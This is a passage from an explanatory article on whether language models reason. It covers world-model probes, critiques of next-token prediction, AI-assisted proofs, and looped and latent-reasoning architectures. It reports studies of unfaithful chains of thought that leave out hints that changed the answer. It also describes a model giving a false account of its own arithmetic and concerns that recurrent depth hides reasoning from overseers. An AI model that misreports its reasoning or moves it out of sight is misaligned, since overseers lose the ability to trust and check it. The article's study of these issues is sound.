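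It is also unclear what result would count against the conclusion of "Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) that models can't learn meaning from text alone. The paper discusses models that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. It acknowledges that if these models became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict its conclusion, but then suggests that accurate translation may not require understanding. If a critic can respond to any success this way, the claim only defines understanding and doesn't predict what models will be unable to do.

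### A board that the model never saw

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether a model can learn about a hidden world from text alone. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves in the board game Othello, in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. The model was given no board, no rules, and no indication that the symbols stood for squares. It learned to predict a legal next move almost every time, even in games whose openings the researchers had left out of its training data.

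Probes could read from the model's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different disc on one square, the model's suggested moves changed to ones that were legal on the altered board. So the model was using its representation of the board to choose moves. Neel Nanda and colleagues found a simpler version of this representation in 2023. The model tracks which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, rather than which are black.

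Rothschild's *Language and Thought* (2024) cites both studies as direct evidence that language models work by building models of the world. The studies do refute the idea that a system trained on form can only match surface patterns. But Othello is an unusually favorable case, because the moves completely determine the board, whereas ordinary text leaves out most of what it describes. Othello-GPT could not pick out an Othello board in a photograph. Bender and Koller allow that a system can learn hidden structure within form, and they could reply that Othello-GPT learned this structure but not what the symbols refer to.

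An internal model can also be less accurate than the answers suggest. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. It gave valid routes nearly every time, but the street map implied by its answers included streets that do not exist. When they closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to about two thirds.

### What "next-token prediction" describes

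Another common argument is that a language model cannot be reasoning because it only predicts the next token. Federico Nanni, a data scientist at the Alan Turing Institute, makes this argument in *Not how you build a digital mind* (Live Science, June 2026). He says that asking a model to think step by step is a trick and that the result is "still just next‑token prediction dressed up as a chain of thought".

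Scott Alexander replies to this kind of argument in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argues that predicting the next token is the goal that shaped the model during training, and that this doesn't determine what the model does internally to achieve it. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing algebra is not thinking about reproduction. As an example of a mechanism that would be hard to guess from the training goal, Alexander describes how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which Anthropic researchers had studied. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares it with the length of the line by rotating such curves.

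Alexander is right that the training goal doesn't rule out understanding, but it doesn't establish it either. A model can lower its prediction error by learning to add, or by memorizing many sums and guessing the rest. GPT-3 seems to have done something like the latter with multiplication, since it failed on numbers longer than those in its training examples. Alexander thinks the inside of a language model probably amounts to a model of the world, as it does in a person. Othello-GPT shows that a language model can form a world model, but researchers have to check for this separately for each skill.

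The description is also out of date as an account of training, since reasoning models learn from rewards for correct answers as well.

### Errors no competent reasoner would make

Arkoudas bases the case against GPT-4 on its mistakes rather than its training goal. Arkoudas gave it 21 mostly new problems, discussed its answers with it, and judged that it solved none of them. Arkoudas also writes that language models are not mere "stochastic parrots", a phrase Bender and others coined in 2021 for systems that stitch together likely words without regard to meaning.

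In one problem, Mable's heart rate was measured at 9 a.m. and she died at 11 p.m. Asked whether she was alive at noon, GPT-4 answered that the data did not settle it. In another, GPT-4 was asked for an example where every P is a Q, but some object a is a P and not a Q. No such example can exist. GPT-4 proposed even numbers for P, positive numbers for Q and −2 for a. It wrote that not all even numbers are positive, but still claimed that the example worked.

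Arkoudas anticipates the reply that people make mistakes too. He answers that a tired person who slips then corrects the mistake. Someone who kept making these mistakes under questioning would lack basic concepts such as logical implication, and if that person also gave some flawless proofs, we would suspect they had memorized them.

This was a reasonable judgment about GPT-4, but the inference works better for people than for models. People's skills tend to come together, so anyone who can prove a theorem can also count to 30. Models have a different mix of strengths. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could not count long lists of identical letters. Yet in 2026, according to Smithsonian Magazine, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used one of Anthropic's models to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem in algebra. By Arkoudas's standard, such counting errors would suggest that a model's successes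 come from memorization. But the model could not have memorized a disproof, because nobody had found one before.

Arkoudas also considers an argument from complexity. No algorithm can solve every reasoning problem, and even restricted kinds of logic can require exponential time. Arkoudas accepts in reply that problems in practice are often easier than the worst case and that people are imperfect reasoners too. The paper therefore treats how well any given model reasons as a question to settle by testing. Arkoudas considered it implausible, but not impossible, that a system based on language models would reason as well as a well-trained engineer of average intelligence.

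### Do the written steps show how the model got its answer?

Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, who built PlanBench, argue that a model's chain of thought is poor evidence that it reasons, even if reasoning means justifying a conclusion, because the written steps need not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it does reflect that computation.

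In 2025 the group trained small transformers from scratch to solve mazes. The training examples included the steps of a standard search algorithm, so a program could check every step the models wrote. The models often reached the right answer through invalid steps. The group then trained models on examples in which the steps came from unrelated mazes. These models did about as well as the first ones, and in some cases better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

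In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers included a suggested answer in the question and looked at cases where it changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the suggestion in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the rest, the chain of thought gave other reasons for the answer.

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which also found that the model plans rhymes, traced how it adds 36 and 59. The model computed the approximate size of the sum along one route and the exact last digit along another, then combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the one. It had apparently learned to add and to explain addition separately.

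However, an unfaithful explanation doesn't show that the model didn't reason. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right, more than chose any other, but people said they had chosen based on quality, and none mentioned position. People can reason even though they sometimes give false accounts of their own choices.

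It also matters whether a model writes its steps before or after the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition afterward, so the explanation could not have affected the sum. Steps written beforehand can be part of the computation, and for long lists of A5 shuffles they have to be, if the usual conjecture about circuits holds. The mazes were probably easy enough for the models to solve mostly within their layers, which would explain why irrelevant steps did no harm.

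A model can also need its chain to reach an answer even if the chain omits some of what influenced that answer. It might write down the results it needs later but leave out the hint that led it to choose one answer over another. Kambhampati's group is right that a sensible-looking chain doesn't prove that the model followed it, but that doesn't mean the written steps never contribute to the answer.

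### From one pass to the whole system

Each forward pass of a standard transformer has a fixed depth, but the whole system writes out its steps and rereads them, so its depth grows with every token. The limit on a single pass is therefore not a limit on the whole system, and it does not show that a language model cannot really reason.

People also do very little in a single step. Most can see at a glance that there are three coins on a table but have to count eleven, and few can multiply 47 by 86 without intermediate results. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that neurons need several milliseconds to respond. The brain can therefore perform only about 100 serial steps during a judgment that takes half a second, similar to the number of layers in a large model.

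People keep richer intermediate results in mind than a token can carry, and can revise them silently. This may well make human thought more efficient per step, but a difference in how much each step passes on doesn't show that a series of written steps isn't reasoning.

A more radical objection comes from the philosopher John Searle, whom Bender and Koller also cite. In his 1980 thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules in books. The answers are perfect, but Searle says nothing in the room understands Chinese. A standard reply is that the whole system of person, rules and books understands Chinese, even though the person alone doesn't.

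The depth of a forward pass has no bearing on who is right. Searle's argument applies to every program that manipulates symbols, including one that can loop forever, so a deeper architecture would not satisfy him. His argument also implies nothing about what a program can do, whereas Bender and Koller expect a system trained only on form to fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

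On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, writing about 130 billion tokens. The agents proved that a blowup can happen under a smooth outside force. Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, confirmed the result.

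The strategy came from two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), they had shown how to combine an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that blows up. But their method needed an irregular outside force, and the prize problem requires a smooth one, so the missing step was to make the force smooth.

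On November 20, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, a title that mocks the 2021 phrase "stochastic parrots". Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians verified all the steps with several proof checkers.

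These results show that language models can do more than reproduce or lightly reword their training data. The Navier–Stokes case is less clear because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working with Alpöge on related problems, had put drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. According to Live Science, OpenAI said on X that neither its staff nor its agents saw this work before its release, but that it could not rule out that anonymized usage data had helped improve its models. Even so, Buckmaster and Alpöge had at most an unverified proof of a somewhat easier version, so their drafts did not contain the solution. The Riemann hypothesis had no earlier proof for a model to copy.

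The proofs also refute Arkoudas's guess about engineers, at least in mathematics. But Arkoudas predicted that proof checking would become more important if models got better at reasoning, and both results depended on such checking.

LeCun's formula for accumulating errors fits the evidence least well. The Navier–Stokes agents each wrote about 13 million tokens on average. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible error, an agent would have had about a two-in-a-million chance of writing that much without one. But agents can abandon failed attempts, read one another's messages and correct steps that a checker rejects, so the assumption that errors are permanent is false for such a system.

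A critic can still give part of the credit to Lean. Kambhampati's group has long argued that language models should propose solutions for other programs to verify, and both proofs fit that description. But Lean can only confirm that a step is valid, not that it leads toward the theorem. There are endlessly many valid steps, so the models and the people directing them had to choose the useful ones.

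The result doesn't answer other criticisms. The success of 10,000 agents with a proof checker is little evidence of how reliable one agent is on one question. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent "the most horrendous I have ever read". The result also doesn't contradict the theorems about a single pass, because the agents wrote out their work. OpenAI used an internal model that is not public, so the result doesn't establish what a standard transformer can do.

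The proofs also leave Bender and Koller's main point open. Form comes closest to being enough in mathematics, since Lean checks a proof purely by manipulating symbols. But as Quanta Magazine notes, people still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the one mathematicians meant. That requires comparing an expression with an intention, and in both cases people made the final judgment.

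### What sceptics say now

The June report in Live Science covers a February 2026 survey of research on reasoning failures. The survey criticizes the tests behind claims of progress because rewording a question can change the result, test questions leak into training data, and most tests score only the final answer, not the reasoning.

Open problems with computer-checked proofs avoid the last two complaints, since there is no answer to leak and Lean checks every step. The complaint about rewording still applies, although that brittleness comes mostly from training rather than from the depth of a pass.

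Peiyang Song, who co-wrote the survey, calls the progress of neural networks extraordinary but doubts that more data and larger models alone will remove all reasoning failures. Human-level reasoning may require new architectures, better internal models of the world and more robust training. The autumn proofs don't contradict this, because a model can prove a famous theorem and still fail in other ways. Three months before the Navier–Stokes result, Nanni went further and said that "we've basically found the limits of transformers". That claim is much harder to defend now, unless the models behind the proofs turn out to have a substantially different design.

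Mathematicians who follow AI have mostly stopped arguing about whether it can do mathematics. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the moment AI overtook humans in arguably their hardest mental activity.

### More than one kind of understanding

In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in language technology, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% disagreed. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute cite this split in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023) and suggest that the two sides may be arguing about different things. People understand through concepts and causal models built from limited experience, while language models draw on statistical patterns in far more text than anyone could read.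 Using these patterns may be another form of understanding, with its own strengths and weaknesses. Mitchell and Krakauer call for a science that could distinguish these forms and determine which problems each one suits.

The proposal helps only if each kind of understanding has its own test. Otherwise people could excuse any failure as a different kind of understanding, just as they can dismiss any success as not real understanding. A system with the human kind of understanding should still answer correctly when a question is reworded, learn from few examples, and give short explanations that carry over to new cases.

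Rothschild avoids the word "understand" and asks only whether a system draws reasonable conclusions across many subjects, such as physics, numbers and other people's aims. Language models reason by this standard, and when the chapter first appeared in 2024, they were the only AI systems that did so broadly. To show that this takes more than fluency, Rothschild imagines a "fluent idiot" that produces grammatical sentences on roughly the right topic. Asked why US states have different birds as mascots, it might reply that birds build nests in many states.

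Rothschild's explanation is that language leaves out irrelevant detail. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits, while a 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million. A system that predicts video first has to find the distinctions people care about, which text already makes. If this is right, Bender and Koller underestimate how much text contains, because earlier speakers have sorted the world into useful categories. Rothschild says a video model that reasoned well about causes and people without any language training would refute the thesis. In a note from May 2026, Rothschild adds that reasoning models support the argument, which is plausible because they improve their answers by producing more language.

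But a model can reach a good conclusion without careful thought. In Rothschild's own example, GPT-4o is asked what happens to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg. It answers that the roll will roll toward the low side and perhaps fall off. Rothschild calls the answer cogent, but it doesn't account for a roll standing on its end, which would probably stay where it is.

The Riemann proof separates these kinds of understanding more clearly than any test question. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but not yet why. The system that produced the proof drew millions of correct conclusions, so it reasoned extremely well by Rothschild's standard, but the proof came with no short explanation. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it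 an "unreadable travesty of slop".

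## Which architectures let a model compute for longer before it answers?

The AI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem wrote about 130 billion tokens, and every token gave them another pass through the layers. A model can also gain depth by running some of its layers again before it writes the next token. Researchers have tried this since 2016, and by 2026 some companies had released models that use it.

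### Early attempts to let the model choose

In 2016 Alex Graves of Google DeepMind proposed adaptive computation time for recurrent networks, which read a text one symbol at a time and carry a state vector along. After each symbol, the network updates its state one or more times. Each update also produces a halting value h between 0 and 1, and the network moves on at the first update N for which

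h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is a small number such as 0.01. The output is an average of the N states, weighted by their halting values, with the last weight cut so that the total is 1. If the values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the network stops after three updates and uses the weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Because a small change in a halting value changes the output only slightly, ordinary training can adjust when the network stops. Training also penalizes each extra update, since nothing else would discourage the network from running on.

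Graves's networks learned to judge whether a list held an odd or even number of ones, which they could not do with a single update. The method helped little on ordinary text, and the results depended heavily on the size of the penalty.

The Universal Transformer, which Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies one transformer layer repeatedly. Each position can halt separately, and its vector then stays fixed so that other positions can still use it. In English-to-German translation, a version with a fixed number of repetitions scored 0.9 points higher on a 100-point scale than a standard transformer with about as many parameters. But a single shared layer has to be much larger to hold as many parameters as several separate ones, so the Universal Transformer also did more computation per word. Many later comparisons also match the number of parameters but not the amount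 of computation.

### Looped language models

Most looped language models have three parts. A few opening layers A turn the text x into vectors e, a block B then runs r times, and a few closing layers C produce the prediction:

e = A(x), then sᵢ = B(sᵢ₋₁, e) for i = 1 to r, then output = C(s_r)

The block receives e again on every loop, which *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) calls input injection. This keeps the original text available no matter how much the state s has changed.

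Jonas Geiping and colleagues released the best-known model of this kind, Huginn, in February 2025. It has 3.5 billion parameters and consists of two opening layers, four repeated layers and two closing layers, so 32 loops amount to 132 layers. For each training step, the researchers drew the number of loops at random, with an average of 32, so that the repeated layers would learn to work at many depths. To save memory, they adjusted the parameters using only the last eight loops. The software can stop looping once another loop barely changes the predicted probabilities, although Huginn has no trained stopping rule.

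After 180 billion training tokens, Huginn solved about 10% of GSM8K problems with 32 loops, and a similar model without loops solved about 2%. The two models were roughly equal in size and training data, but not in computation. According to *Solve the Loop* (2026), training a looped model can take as much raw computation as training an ordinary one ten times larger. Both models could also write out their steps. When Wenquan Lu and colleagues later made Huginn answer grade-school problems immediately, extra loops helped only marginally, and the scores stayed far below those with written steps.

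Ouro, from Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues in October 2025, repeats its whole stack of layers up to four times. After each loop, a small gate estimates the probability that the model should stop. Training weights the prediction error at each loop by these probabilities, and an additional term keeps the gate from always stopping at the same loop. In a second stage of training, the gate learns to continue only when another loop reduces the error. In use, the model stops looping when the accumulated probability passes a threshold the user sets.

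The two Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens and matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters on many tests. Four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take roughly as much computation as one pass through 10 billion, so the larger Ouro saved memory but little computation. The researchers also found that looping did not let a model store more facts per parameter but did make it better at combining them. This fits the back-patching experiments, in which models often stored both facts but retrieved the first too late to look up the second.

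More loops are not always better. Ouro's developers began training with eight loops but cut the number to four because training became unstable, and the finished models got worse when run for more than four. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes extra loops at test time as generally unreliable in looped models.

The later loops may also contribute less than the computation they use would suggest. Zhang (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, compared the prediction after an earlier loop with the final one and used the difference to guide the choice of tokens. Without further training, this raised the 2024 AIME score of Ouro's 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning version from 61.9% to 73.3%. Across four families of looped models, running half the loops with this method worked at least as well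 as running all of them without it.

### What a loop is worth

Suppose a developer can double the computation used by a 12-layer model. The model could run those layers twice or have 24 different layers. Both options have the same depth and require about the same computation, but the second has twice as many parameters in which to store what it learns.

Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues made this comparison in 2025. On addition, multi-hop look-ups and other reasoning tasks, a looped model nearly matched an ordinary model of the same total depth and clearly beat one with the same number of parameters. On recalling facts, it lagged further behind the deeper model. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes an estimate that running a block twice helps about as much as having 1.38 times as many parameters. If so, looping improves a model without adding parameters, but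 using the same computation for new layers improves it more.

Looping is still attractive when memory is the main constraint. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from 2026, was trained on 28 trillion tokens and runs 22 layers twice. According to machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka's summary of its technical report, two passes gave the best trade-off and kept about 75% of a standard architecture's token efficiency. More passes barely improved results and made training much slower.

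| Model | Parameters | Usual number of loops | Layers per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (2025) | 3.5 billion | 32 | 132 |
| Ouro (2025) | 2.6 billion | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2 (2026) | 3 billion | 2 | 44 |

A literature summary in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* lists Loopie, from July 2026, as the largest looped model published by then. It has 20 billion parameters, with about 2 billion active for each token. Like Nanbeige, it uses two loops. These details need checking, because an AI model wrote the summary and the post's author had not read most of the papers.

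Chains of thought add far more depth than any of these designs. Ouro's three extra loops add 144 layers, the same as writing three more tokens with one loop each. Four loops therefore cannot replace a chain of thousands of tokens, though looping can make each written token more useful.

Bai (2026), in *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer*, reports better results from changing what one loop passes to the next. After training on 400 billion tokens, the design beat OLMo3, a standard transformer, at 700 million, 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The smallest version reached the same prediction error as OLMo3 with 1.7 times fewer training tokens. At 3 billion parameters, average accuracy on ten tasks was 2.1 percentage points higher. However, processing each token several times takes more compute, so a comparison by training tokens does not show which design is better at equal training compute.

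### Feeding the last vector back in

In December 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues, mostly at Meta, proposed Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". An ordinary model turns its final vector into a token, and the next pass begins from that token. Coconut skips the token and uses the final vector as the input at the next position, so the whole vector passes from the last layer back to the first, instead of only the few bits that fit in a token.

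The researchers trained GPT-2 on problems with written solutions and gradually replaced the written steps with these latent thoughts, starting with the first step. Coconut used a preset number of latent thoughts, six on the tests below, before writing its answer. In ProsQA, the model must work out which of two conclusions follows from a set of interlinked statements such as "every lempus is a yumpus".

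| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Latent thoughts | 34.1% | 97.0% |

All three methods used the same small model. On GSM8K, latent thoughts did worse than written steps but took about a third as many passes. On ProsQA, where a wrong turn leads to a dead end, latent thoughts did much better than written steps. The researchers attribute this to a vector's ability to represent several routes at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one.

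Hanlin Zhu and colleagues showed in 2025 that this is possible in principle by constructing a two-layer transformer that finds paths in a network of points joined by one-way links. Each latent thought holds the set of all points reached so far, and the next thought extends the set by one link. The number of thoughts needed is the largest number of links on the shortest route between any two connected points. For a network of n points, the best known construction with written steps needs a number of steps proportional to n².

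Coconut depends heavily on its gradual training. When the researchers introduced all the latent thoughts at once, the model scored 14.4% on GSM8K, slightly lower than when it answered immediately. *Solve the Loop* describes latent-thinking models in general as still fragile and hard to optimize. Coconut was also tested on GPT-2, which was already five years old and still did best on the mathematics problems when it wrote out its reasoning.

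### Small networks that revise an answer

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues released in June 2025, has 27 million parameters and trains on about 1,000 examples of one kind of puzzle. It is not a language model. It consists of two small transformer modules, one of which updates several times for every update of the other. After several of these cycles, the model gives a complete answer. It can repeat this process from its current state, for up to 16 rounds in total. Training compares the answer with the correct one after every round. The model also learns to estimate whether another round would help and can use this estimate to stop.

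The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published that October, replaces the two modules with a single two-layer network f. Given the puzzle x, a current answer y and a working state z, it repeats

z ← f(x, y, z) six times, then y ← f(y, z) once

With three such cycles per round and 16 rounds, the two layers reach an effective depth of 672 layers. HRM was trained by backpropagating through only the last update of each module, while TRM backpropagates through all seven steps of the last cycle. TRM also learns to estimate how likely its current answer is to be correct. During training it moves on to a new puzzle when this estimate is high, but in tests it runs all 16 rounds.

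Sudoku-Extreme contains very hard number puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 asks for the rule that turns one colored grid into another, given a few examples.

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 27 million | 0% | 0% |
| HRM (2025) | 27 million | 55% | 5% |
| TRM (2025) | 5–7 million | 87.4% | 7.8% |
| InfiLoop (2026) | 7 million | 97.9% | 13.6% |

On the older and easier ARC-AGI-1, HRM scored 40.3%, compared with 21% for the ordinary transformer. In these comparisons, the transformer was as large as HRM but answered in one pass, so it did far less computation.

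The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests, examined HRM in August 2025 and found that the hierarchy contributed little to its performance. HRM scored 32% on non-public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Replacing its two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, while keeping the rounds of revision, changed the score by no more than about five percentage points. Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points. Training with revision also helped a model that answered in a single round at test time, so part of the benefit came from better training rather than greater depth.

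The foundation also trained a version only on the example grids from the test tasks, and it scored 31% on the public tasks, compared with 41% with the full training data. Most of the performance therefore came from fitting the test tasks, and little from skills learned on other tasks. HRM and TRM show that repetition can make up for size when data are scarce. However, a network that has learned only Sudoku can do nothing else, and a short conventional program can solve every Sudoku.

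Liu (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, found that when such networks run for much longer, later loops can overwrite correct deductions and even undo a finished solution. InfiLoop addresses this by keeping a running summary of earlier states and learning how much of each new update to accept. On Sudoku-Extreme, it kept improving beyond 20,000 steps. This is the clearest case so far of extra depth at test time improving a model's answers, though only on one kind of puzzle.

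### What loops add in theory

A transformer that always loops four times has a fixed depth, so it is still in TC0. Looping takes a transformer out of that class only if the number of loops grows with the input length, n. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) studied transformers with a polynomial number of blank padding tokens and a number of loops proportional to (log n)^d, where d is 1 or more. They showed that these transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC^d, which is defined like TC0 except that the circuit's depth may grow in proportion to (log n)^d.

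In outline, the padding tokens provide room for the gates of a circuit, and each loop evaluates one more level of gates. The model must first determine which gates connect to which by finding paths through a network, which also takes about log n loops.

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, log₂ n is about 10 and its square is about 100. Ten loops, or a small multiple of that, would be enough for tasks such as evaluating logical formulas, finding paths through one-way links, and parsing nested structures like those in programming languages. A transformer that instead writes out a logarithmic number of steps can still solve only problems in LOGSPACE. A loop does more than a written step because it updates every position at once, while a written step adds only one token.

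If d can be any fixed number, these models can solve every problem in NC, but P-complete problems would still need far more loops unless P equals NC. The proofs assume idealized attention that uses only the highest-scoring positions, and they don't show that training would find the right parameters.

### The serial scaling hypothesis

Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC^d for every d. In their serial scaling hypothesis, they propose that progress on many important problems in reasoning, decision making and modeling physical systems requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computation.

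One of their examples is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules determine each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbors. The rules can imitate any computer, so predicting a cell's value many steps later is P-complete, like evaluating a circuit. Colliding billiard balls can also imitate a computer. If some balls roll out of view in a video and the model has not kept track of them, it has to work through every collision since they left view to predict where they will reappear.

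The hypothesis combines a mathematical claim with an empirical one. If NC and P differ, as is usually conjectured, some problems are inherently serial. It is less clear how often the hard cases arise in practice, since most real systems of colliding balls don't simulate computers. Liu and colleagues count both repeated layers and chains of thought as ways to solve serial problems, so the hypothesis doesn't favor one over the other.

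### Why many diffusion steps can still be shallow

Diffusion models start from random noise and run a network many times, removing some of the noise each time. Most image generators work this way, and so do some experimental language models. The repeated runs don't necessarily make the computation deeper. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network is in TC0, the whole diffusion model is too, even with infinitely many steps.

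This is because the network is trained to estimate the clean answer from the prompt and a noisy version of the answer. If the prompt fully determines the answer, the right estimate is that answer at any noise level. A network that had learned this task perfectly would therefore give the answer at the first step, and the remaining steps would add nothing.

The full proof also covers models that are right only with high probability. It relies on known results about how quickly diffusion converges. For an answer of fixed size, the number of steps needed to get close to the final result does not grow with the length of the prompt. The whole computation is therefore still a shallow circuit, because it runs a constant number of shallow circuits in a row.

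The theorem thus assumes that the network has learned the denoising task well and that it produces only an answer of fixed size. A network trained differently could use its steps like the loops of a looped transformer. The result also doesn't apply to a diffusion model that generates a long text containing its working. Many diffusion language models start from blank tokens and fill in a few at a time, so a token filled in early can record an intermediate result for later steps. Anej Svete and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2025 that such models are as powerful as looped transformers with padding and can solve every problem a transformer can solve with a chain of thought.

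### Why most large models still write their steps

Written steps fit the way developers already train transformers. When the training text includes a worked solution, the hardware can process all its tokens at once because every earlier token is known. Each of Coconut's latent thoughts must be computed before the next, so training with six of them takes seven consecutive passes. The web also contains plenty of written solutions but no examples of good latent thoughts. Looped models can still process all positions in parallel, though each pass takes longer.

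Repeating the same layers also makes training less stable. A small disturbance that grows by 10% per loop will be 21 times as large after 32 loops, while one that shrinks by 10% per loop will fall to 3% of its original size, and the early loops will then receive almost no training signal. Techniques such as input injection and random loop counts reduce the problem, but they add design choices that a standard transformer doesn't require.

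Ma (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, notes that each loop requires more compute during pretraining, prompt processing, answer generation and reinforcement learning. Stopping early on easy tokens saves some of this compute, but a later token may then need keys and values that were never computed, such as those from the fourth loop of an earlier token that stopped after two.

Ma solves this by training the model so that its state settles near a fixed point, which another loop would leave unchanged. The model then stores only each token's final keys and values, which later tokens use in every loop. This cut the stored keys and values to a third in a model with 1.6 billion parameters, which matched the average test score of a model that was trained at one fixed depth and stored the keys and values from every loop.

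As a side effect, sharing keys and values this way lets the first loop at a new token read what the last loop computed at the previous one. In a standard transformer, a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only as a written token. With sharing, results can in principle pass from token to token without being written down, so the model's longest serial computation could grow with the length of the text and far exceed the number of layers run for a single token.

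### What OpenAI has said about Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the most prominent model reported to use loops. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, writes that OpenAI used loops in part of the model. Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited their use so that the written reasoning stays legible, and Pachocki said more details would follow. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, points out that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When asked for details, the company only referred to Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The training section of OpenAI's system card does not mention loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* gives a guess of three or four loops.

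Raschka considers looping a minor change, because a larger ordinary model would also do more computation before each token. But the UK AI Security Institute estimates that Astra's time horizon on maths without a chain of thought is nearly nine times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A modest increase in depth could explain much of that gain. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites experiments in which open models with 1.3 times as many layers had twice this horizon. At that rate, doubling the depth would multiply the horizon by about six. But the open models also differed in other ways, repeated layers probably help less than new ones, and OpenAI has not said how much deeper Astra is than Sol.

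## Would world models or separate planning programs do better?

Loops and written steps give a language model more computation, but the model still does the planning itself. LeCun wants to replace the language model with a system that predicts the effects of possible actions and searches for those that lead to its goal. Other researchers keep the language model and connect it to a conventional program that finds or checks the plan.

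### LeCun's alternative

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) outlines the design. Its central part is a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts where they lead, and a cost module rates the outcome with a single number, the cost. The actor then adjusts the actions to lower it. The design also includes a configurator, which sets up the other parts for each task, and a critic, which estimates future costs. The outline leaves open how to train these two parts, and the robot systems described below don't use them.

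A world model that predicted every pixel of the next image would waste effort. A driver has to anticipate what other cars will do, but not where each leaf on a nearby tree will be. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, therefore turns the present x and the future y into vectors and predicts one vector from the other:

sₓ = Enc(x) and s_y = Enc(y), trained so that Pred(sₓ) is close to s_y

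The encoder can leave out details that are hard to predict. But it could also make prediction trivial by giving every input the same vector, so training needs an extra loss term to keep the vectors informative.

According to *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026), LeCun starts with images and video because text is already a compressed description of the world, and predicting it means modeling how people communicate rather than how objects behave.

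LeCun left Meta to pursue this approach at Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. The Paris company launched in January 2026, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, puts its first funding round at a reported $1 billion.

### The planning loop on a robot arm

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a working version. The researchers trained an encoder with a billion parameters on a large collection of videos and images. They then left the encoder unchanged and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's recorded movements. Each action is seven numbers that specify changes in the hand's position and angle and in how far its gripper is open.

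A person sets the goal with a photo, such as one of the hand holding a cup. The system then works as follows:

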